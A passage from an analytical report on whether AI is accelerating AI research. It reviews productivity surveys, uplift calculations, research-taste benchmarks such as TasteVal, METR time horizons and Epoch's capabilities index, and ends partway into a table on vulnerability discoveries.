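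People also use AI mostly for tasks that suit it. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. Even 2.5 may overstate the gain in value. If the researcher also spent half of each eight-hour day coding before AI, the same work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a speed-up of 1.6.

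Anthropic's March poll avoided part of this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. But such a project can still contain many small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, and it is hard for respondents to mentally subtract these.

### What a true fourfold gain would mean

How much a gain in the value of one person's work speeds up AI progress depends on the rest of the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from a strict reading of the fourfold figure. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff worked without AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, in everything from coding to meetings, without getting tired. Redwood Research calls this a fourfold "serial labor acceleration".

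It estimates the effect in two steps. The first uses the same formula as Kwa's estimate, in which researchers who work four times as fast with the same compute improve algorithms about

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

times as fast. But only about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, in Redwood Research's view. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress therefore becomes

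(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. By this calculation, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower because he left out the second step.

Redwood Research thinks a true fourfold gain is very unlikely. Its rough guess for Mythos Preview was a 1.55-fold gain, and it suspected that well-informed people at Anthropic would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. In the same formula, a 1.55-fold gain speeds up overall progress by about 18 per cent, which fits Amodei's guess of 15 to 20 per cent that February. If the gain were fourfold, Redwood Research would cut its median forecast of the time until coding is automated from four years to about 1.3, mostly because models would already have to be much more capable than it had thought, and less because progress would be faster.

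These conversions are very uncertain. Redwood Research considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers' labour, and across that range a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the uplift it had observed was the fourfold gain in the poll, Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree by a factor of about eight on how much uplift a doubling requires.

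Redwood Research's formula implies that an uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast. That is well above METR's central estimate, which is that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed as of October 2026. The formula might be wrong, but it seems more likely that people who report a twelvefold gain don't mean that everything they do is twelve times as fast.

They may mean, for instance, that they have the equivalent of a dozen assistants. Redwood Research thinks that making everyone four times as fast would be much more useful than having four times as many people. The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes are one reason. A researcher who directs several agents gets some of the benefit of speed and some of the benefit of numbers, because each agent works fast but the agents have to divide up the work.

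Waiting for computers also limits the gain. Suppose a project takes five days of human work and five days of training runs that must happen one after another. If the human work becomes twelve times as fast, the project still takes almost five and a half days, so it finishes less than twice as fast. The researcher could start other projects during the runs, but those need chips too. A single researcher may be able to get more compute by running more experiments, but if everyone at the company tries this, they compete for the same chips.

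### What the rising estimates can show

The change from one survey to the next might be informative even if the size of these gains is unreliable. If people always overestimated their gains by a factor of 1.5, the ratio between two surveys would still be correct, and the rise from 6 to 12 in Anthropic's informal polls would be a real doubling.

But the exaggeration probably grows as AI improves. Better models make more tasks quick enough to be worth trying, so a growing share of the apparent speed-up comes from work that people would once have skipped. People also find it harder to remember what work was like without AI. One Anthropic employee had not written code by hand for about five months, and someone in that position has to guess how long a task would take the old way.

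Anthropic's full series of results also mixes medians with means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's heaviest AI users, which wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong, the median gain was 2 but the mean was over 3. The respondents also changed, from a broad group of engineers and researchers to those using the company's best internal model. The rise from 1.5 to 12 in just over a year is therefore not evidence that uplift grew eightfold. The two informal polls are easier to compare with each other, but METR's doubts about careless answers apply to both.

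METR's trials don't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. Developers in the first trial took 19 per cent longer with AI, and those who returned for the second took 18 per cent less time. At those rates, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it in the first trial and 82 in the second, so speed with AI rose by a factor of about 1.45. In METR's survey, the median estimate of AI's effect on value rose from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026, a factor of about 1.5. The close match is partly luck, since the trials have wide margins of error, only ten of the 16 original developers returned, and the survey relied on memory. But the trials and the survey have different weaknesses, and both suggest a substantial rise. The second trial probably missed some of the largest gains, so the real rise may have been bigger.

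This rise in uplift matters more for the loop gain than the level does, though some of the rise surely comes from people learning to use the tools. To separate that learning from the effect of better models, a company would have to give the same people an old model and a new one in the same month and compare their work.

METR's participants expect the rise to slow. Their median forecast for March 2027 is 2.5 times, 25% higher than the year before. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare this forecast with what they report.

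## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

The loop gain depends partly on how many parts of research AI later takes over. Surveys and trials don't show which parts AI could do alone, because they measure how much people get done with AI's help. Evaluators study this by giving AI systems research tasks to complete without human help. AI already far outperforms people on some tasks where a program can score the answer, but so far it has mostly failed when it also had to decide what would count as a good answer.

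### Making a program run faster

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and telling it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

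If the original code took 100 minutes, the person's version would take 25 and Mythos Preview's would take less than 2. Anthropic warns that this doesn't represent a real-world speed-up in training, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that engineers have already tuned leaves much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, for instance, shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent. Anthropic's comparison also covers only eight hours of human work, and a person with a month might speed up the code by well over 4 times. The comparison between models is more informative, because the task stayed the same while the result improved 17-fold in 11 months.

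### Choosing experiments

In Anthropic's test, a bad idea wastes only the time it takes to run the program again. In most AI research, it also wastes scarce computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore tests how well models choose experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark covers design and interpretation.

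The test has eight tasks, including selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. A program scores the final result on data that the model under test never sees.

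Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same budgets, but had to design and interpret their experiments without AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 counts as twice as efficient.

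Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The interval is wide because there were few tasks and a model's results on them often differ by orders of magnitude.

Efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn find no significant break in the trend for final scores. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

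The shape of the learning curve may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 10 hours and takes another 30 to reach 100. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 95 counts as a quarter as efficient as the expert, while a model that reaches 100 in the same time counts as equally efficient. So a score about 5 per cent higher counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency. The gain is real for a company short of chips, but it doesn't mean models are finding much better solutions than before.

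Models also handled evidence less carefully than the best experts. The experts behind the strongest attempts first measured how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea midway, except when the code had a bug.

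### Choosing the next step in real work

TasteVal's tasks are realistic but artificial. Anthropic instead took examples from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher was about to take a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

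Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64 per cent in April 2026. Each percentage is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The absolute numbers overstate how good the models are because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice was poor. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both percentages apply to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose poorly more than two thirds of the time for its suggestions to beat theirs overall, and they presumably choose poorly less often than that.

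The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge could still prefer a plausible idea that would have wasted just as much time. Anthropic treats the result mainly as a way to compare its models with one another.

A model that is usually worse than the researcher can still be useful. If researchers can recognise when its ideas are better than their own, they can use those and ignore the rest. AI could then speed up research even if it were not good enough to run it.

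### A whole project with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project that Claude agents ran almost from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

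The project had a clear measure of success: how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor were 60 per cent accurate and the strong model 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

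The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. That is under $25 an hour, which is cheap for skilled research. But people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the small models in the experiment, which is a common risk when a project optimises for one score.

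### Open-ended projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without giving them a score to work toward. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so agents couldn't look up the answer. An agent received the main research question from each paper and had to write its own paper about it. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same question, and they graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

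One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of new data differs from the data a prediction model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and a separate budget for chips. They could use the web, delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

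The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. But the agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and the graders said these resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as they failed a weak test. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent failed to build a detector after trying several ways and concluded that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

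An AI reviewer working for the agents rejected every draft, through up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never went back to look for a better approach. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The study is small, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the agents' own AI reviewer found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. In a second attempt at the question about tables, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used better data but again produced nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

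Opus 4.8 was 84% as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. When it had a score to improve, it could choose experiments almost as well as they did, but without one it couldn't tell that its project wasn't making progress.

The research organisation Epoch AI obtained a similar result when it asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). In that technique, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents could use any method that was new to them, but their best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the paper's performance gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

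*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents with even more freedom, since they also chose what to study. Two AI models reviewed five of the resulting papers and judged them suitable for a workshop at best. Their average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. AI reviewers are a weak substitute for experts, but these scores fit the familiar pattern of competent work on ideas of modest interest.

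Epoch also tests models on its own work, which is closer to an ordinary research job than to inventing a new method. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the work by the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65 per cent on average. This score doesn't measure how much work AI would save, because a person still has to find and fix what is wrong with the rest.

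Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee, though two of them led Epoch's general capabilities index.

### Why success clusters where results are cheap to check

An agent that can check its results reliably can succeed even if most of its ideas fail. Suppose each idea has a 3 per cent chance of working. If the agent tries 100 ideas, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one works, and a reliable check will identify it. If the check wrongly passes one bad idea in ten, about 13 ideas will pass, but only about 3 of them will work. Without a check, the agent has to pick an idea at random, with a 3 per cent chance that it works.

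Reinforcement learning also works most easily on tasks that a program can score. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on LessWrong, points out that these tasks are the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the kind of work that models do best, and the results overstate how well models do other work.

TasteVal has this problem too. Jaffe and Sherburn rate their tasks as messier than those behind METR's time horizons, but they chose tasks for their fast, reliable scoring. To see how much this helped, they hid the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

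Opus 5.0 kept its lead over Opus 4.5, however, and was 8 times as efficient when both could see their scores and more than 9 times as efficient when neither could. When scores were hidden, both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. So models seem to be getting better at working without a score, though from a lower level than when they can see one.

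A good check also doesn't help if none of the agent's ideas are good enough. Measuring whether a training technique improves a model is fairly easy, yet the agents in Epoch's test came nowhere near the human result. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature. It found no truly new component in them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the better submissions combined known methods.

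But the experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent modified a known method. A model can therefore beat experts on TasteVal without being able to invent methods, and we would expect a similar result during the growth spurts that Cunningham and Shetty describe. Models could improve quickly while there are still better ways to combine known methods, then slow down when further progress requires a new idea.

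### Whether research taste is a lasting limit

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that AI systems fail at for a while and then learn, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles. Anthropic also thinks that progress could compound even if AI systems lack good taste, because people could set directions while Claude did everything else.

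The second argument depends on how much of the work requires taste. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5 per cent and AI does everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law. But the agents in the shadow evaluations started in reasonable directions and failed later, when they had to judge evidence and give up on bad approaches. If people had to do those jobs as well as set the direction, and all three made up 30 per cent of the work, the limit would be about 3.3 times.

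The best reason to expect taste to remain a problem is that it is hard to train. One approach is to teach models to imitate good researchers. Researchers working with Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which the model has to predict which one experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 per cent of the time. A model could also match researchers' preferences perfectly and still choose projects that fail, because the benchmark doesn't test whether the preferred proposals work.

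It is also unclear how much such training would carry over to other kinds of research. A comment in *TASTE: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals* argues that models would already be much stronger if improvement on one hard-to-check research benchmark easily carried over to others.

Another approach is to learn from experimental results, which AI companies produce in large numbers. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The models have closed about half the gap between simply repeating the previous score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030. This progress is steady but far slower than a doubling every three months.

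Models may also make better decisions if they think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down predictions and set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, though the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

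The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations spotted many of the faults that the human graders considered most serious, so they could perhaps provide the missing training signal. But both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers to find out whether the reviewers can tell them from bad ones.

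Taste seems to be several skills that AI is learning at different speeds. Humans no longer have an advantage at choosing experiments on small tasks with a clear score. AI was clearly weak at knowing when to abandon an approach in mid-2026, but newer models have since overtaken the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. There is even less evidence about how well AI chooses problems. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving agents a published paper and letting them decide what to test next. The measurable skills have improved so quickly that a permanent barrier looks unlikely, but we can't tell from this when the other skills will catch up.

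### From test scores to the pace of progress

None of these tests measures the effect of AI on the pace of a company's progress. It is tempting to calculate one anyway. In the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, progress depends on compute to the power 0.45. If Opus 5.5's taste made every experiment at a company 2.3 times as productive, the company would progress

2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45

times as fast. But this assumes that all its research resembles eight small tasks on a single chip, that its researchers are no better than the recruited experts, and that they weren't already using AI to choose experiments. It also treats a saving in time as if it were extra hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments that run one after another, whereas a frontier company runs many at once.

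Even when AI research is cheap, a shortage of chips could limit how much of it a company can do. For the cost of one expert attempt, the company could pay for about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. But each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, so all 32 would need up to 1,280 chip-hours. If the company has no spare chips, most of the attempts will be delayed.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their evidence, since nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Agents that can't write a decent paper could still speed up development a great deal if most progress comes from improving scores on known metrics. If progress depends on a few original ideas, even agents that excel at every optimisation task might barely change the pace of development.

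Success rates on real work inside a company don't settle the same question either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of these tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026.

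## Public trend data and the growth rates that would show acceleration

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should eventually start to improve faster than they did before. Anyone can check this roughly by plotting the public scores of successive models against their release dates and looking for an upward bend, though it is hard to decide which bends count as evidence.

A bend in a trend line can indicate acceleration only on a scale where the earlier trend was straight, which is a logarithmic scale for steady exponential growth. The steeper slope also has to last for several generations of models, since one unusually large model raises the line without changing its slope afterward. Even a lasting change could come from faster growth in computing power, higher spending or a switch to a different test.

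It's difficult to combine all of this into one measure. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. METR defined this acceleration by the growth over two years of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Two years is long enough to rule out most flukes, but a company that started buying chips much faster could also meet this definition, whether or not AI had helped its researchers.

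### How many models it takes to see a change

Suppose that an index of AI capabilities has been rising by 15 points a year, that a new model comes out every two months, and that each score typically misses the trend by 3 points through chance. Then the pace changes. Someone who fits a new line to the models released since the change will get a slope that is off by some amount, and the typical size of this error is the standard error:

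standard error = 3 / √(sum of squared gaps between each release date and the average date)

For six models, with dates in years, the sum is about 0.49 and its square root about 0.70, so the standard error is 4.3 points a year. If the pace has doubled to 30 points a year, the difference of 15 is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance almost never produces. If the pace has risen 1.3-fold, to 19.5, the difference is about one standard error, and chance alone produces a gap that big, in either direction, about three times in ten.

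| Models since the change | Time from first to last | Standard error (points a year) | Doubled pace, in standard errors | 1.3-fold pace, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 12.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 10 months | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 16 months | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 22 months | 1.5 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

So a doubling of the growth rate takes most of a year to show up clearly, and a 1.3-fold rise takes almost two years. Many estimates of AI's current effect are in the smaller range. A public index could miss the 15 to 20 per cent speed-up that Amodei guessed in February 2026. It could also miss the rise in the earlier example of a damped loop with a gain of 0.5, where growth was only 1.27 times as fast after the first year.

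The calculation lets the new line start at any height, so a one-off jump isn't mistaken for a steeper slope. But it makes a change in slope look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes the old slope is known exactly and the date of the change is known in advance. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the one that fits best will find some apparent changes by chance.

### Time horizons

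METR's time horizon is the best-known series of this kind. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

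GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but its newer estimate for models since 2023 is a little over four months.

Some of that change came from revisions to the test. In January 2026, METR removed flawed tasks and added longer ones. This cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days (METR, 2026). The estimated growth rate since 2023 therefore rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold per year. If the newer tasks are better, so is the newer estimate, but the shift is about as large as some of the accelerations that people hope to detect.

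The series also relies on few tasks to measure the best models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. A company that happened to train its model on similar tasks could have raised the model's measured horizon a lot.

By 2026, the measurement problem had shifted to the longest tasks. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest, which leaves little to set an upper limit on its ability. The confidence interval for its estimated ability runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or between three and four doublings. At the recent pace, this uncertainty equals well over a year of progress. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

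In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia gives METR's top horizon in April 2026 as roughly 17 hours, just past that limit. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 and take a month of the programmer's time.

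METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and this measure has diverged from the 50 per cent one. Todd puts Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours for 50 per cent success, a figure METR later revised, but only one hour for 80 per cent. The 50 per cent figure was above the trend, and the 80 per cent figure was on it or slightly below. The two measures had previously moved together, so noise in the 50 per cent figure could plausibly explain the divergence. Alternatively, models may now complete some very long tasks without having become much more reliable.

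Long time horizons don't translate directly into useful work. A METR study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that even when recent AI agents' code changes passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

### The bend of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

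Epoch AI tested whether growth in the index had sped up by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90 per cent interval for this ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Epoch also found a smaller speed-up, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

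A feedback loop from AI coding can hardly explain why progress sped up in 2024, because AI agents weren't yet much use to researchers. Anthropic didn't preview Claude Code until February 2025, and the developers in METR's first trial were still slower with AI than without it in the months after that.

The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and which companies train heavily by reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the bend. The method used to date the bend can explain the difference, because it forces the trend lines before and after the bend to meet and so dates a September jump to the spring. Epoch AI's newer analysis fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model and found that records rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models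 and 6 for the others. On the day o1 appeared, the reasoning line was already about 4.5 points higher. The gap between the lines changes by almost 8 points a year, so if they are extended backwards, they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation on four measures: the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months of scores. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML a single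 straight line did best, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed a change.

A pair of straight lines means that the pace changed once and then held steady, while a strengthening feedback loop would produce a curve that keeps bending. Several such curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data up to April 2026 couldn't settle which pattern was correct.

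The faster measures also share a bias towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Time horizons and the ECI may have steepened at the same time because both rely on such tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Whether the faster pace can last

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, there is good reason to expect it to fade, because companies started by devoting very little compute to it. When reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the compute in a training run, a tenfold increase raises the run's total compute by 9 per cent. When it takes half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and expects the slower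 rate to return in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It acknowledges that AI's help with research could instead speed up growth further.

Epoch's data, which run to mid-August 2026, show neither a slowdown nor a new acceleration. The record at that point was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, and the trend line for that day was at 162.0. No model beat the record in the next nine weeks, which is not an unusual gap.

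The same line predicts a score of about 169 for a model released in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 165 to 175. If the pace had doubled in June, a typical record in early December would be between 175 and 176. That is barely above the interval, so one model's score won't be enough to tell whether the pace has doubled, and it will take several more releases to find out.

A straight line is also weaker evidence against a loop than it looks. If the easy gains from reinforcement learning are running out while AI's help is growing, the two effects could roughly cancel out, and the index would keep rising at its old rate. Chip density similarly grew at a steady rate for decades, even though each doubling took more researchers. The public trend does count against a large acceleration in the models on sale by August, but it doesn't show how fast they would have improved without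 AI's help.

### Mythos Preview: a jump or a new slope

The sharpest dispute over these trends began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the new model represented about six months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic compared the slope before and after an earlier model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the results, gives ratios between the two slopes of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which model is used as the dividing point.

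That range reflects how little data there was. The higher ratio puts the break at Opus 4.6, the most recent option, which leaves little to fit besides that model and Mythos Preview. In the detection example, a slope drawn through two models released two months apart has a standard error of about 25 points a year, so a slope 4.28 times as steep as the old one would be less than two standard errors from it. People were also looking at this pair because the second model was so good. Mythos Preview's score was unusually uncertain too, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it.

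The jump looked smaller on the public scale. Naam converted Anthropic's scores and got about 161 for Mythos Preview, which is close to Epoch's trend line. Todd reports that this figure is probably slightly too high. Anthropic compared the model with earlier Claude models, while Naam compared it with the best models from every company. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that both charts use the same data, so Naam's is not an independent measurement that contradicts Anthropic's, as some people had thought.

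The public scores suggest why that matters.

| Model | Release | Score on the public index | Epoch's trend line that day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 (Naam) | 159.5 | about +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
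| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

Anthropic was more than four points behind the trend in November and slightly ahead of it in April. A company that is catching up with its rivals improves faster than they do, even if the field as a whole is improving at its usual rate.

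Todd considers three explanations besides a fluke or catching up. First, Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring future progress forward once, but Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Second, AI may be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would help with tasks of any length and keep time horizons accelerating. Third, AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun.

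He finds the first two explanations the most plausible, that the jump was a fluke or catching up, or that it came from a burst of compute. The people who built Mythos Preview used earlier, weaker models, which Todd estimates didn't help nearly enough to triple the pace. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said it couldn't publish the details, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

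The argument about general skills also has a weak point. The same reader noted that getting good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't by itself make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting several years. Longer projects need different abilities, so length may continue to matter at every level of skill.

Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. On the public index, they mostly weren't. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend even on Anthropic's own index, but it was probably a smaller model and so is a weak test. Fable 5 is a better test, and it was only half a point above Epoch's line. By August, Mythos Preview looked much more like a jump than the start of a steeper slope. But the public index leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, and METR's later finding that Anthropic's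 progress had doubled relied partly on such models.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

Besides testing models on benchmarks, researchers can count the discoveries that people and AI have made. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses public records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms up to August to look for changes in slope around the start of the year. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

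Security shows by far the largest change. The table counts newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and converts the 2026 figures to a full-year rate.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
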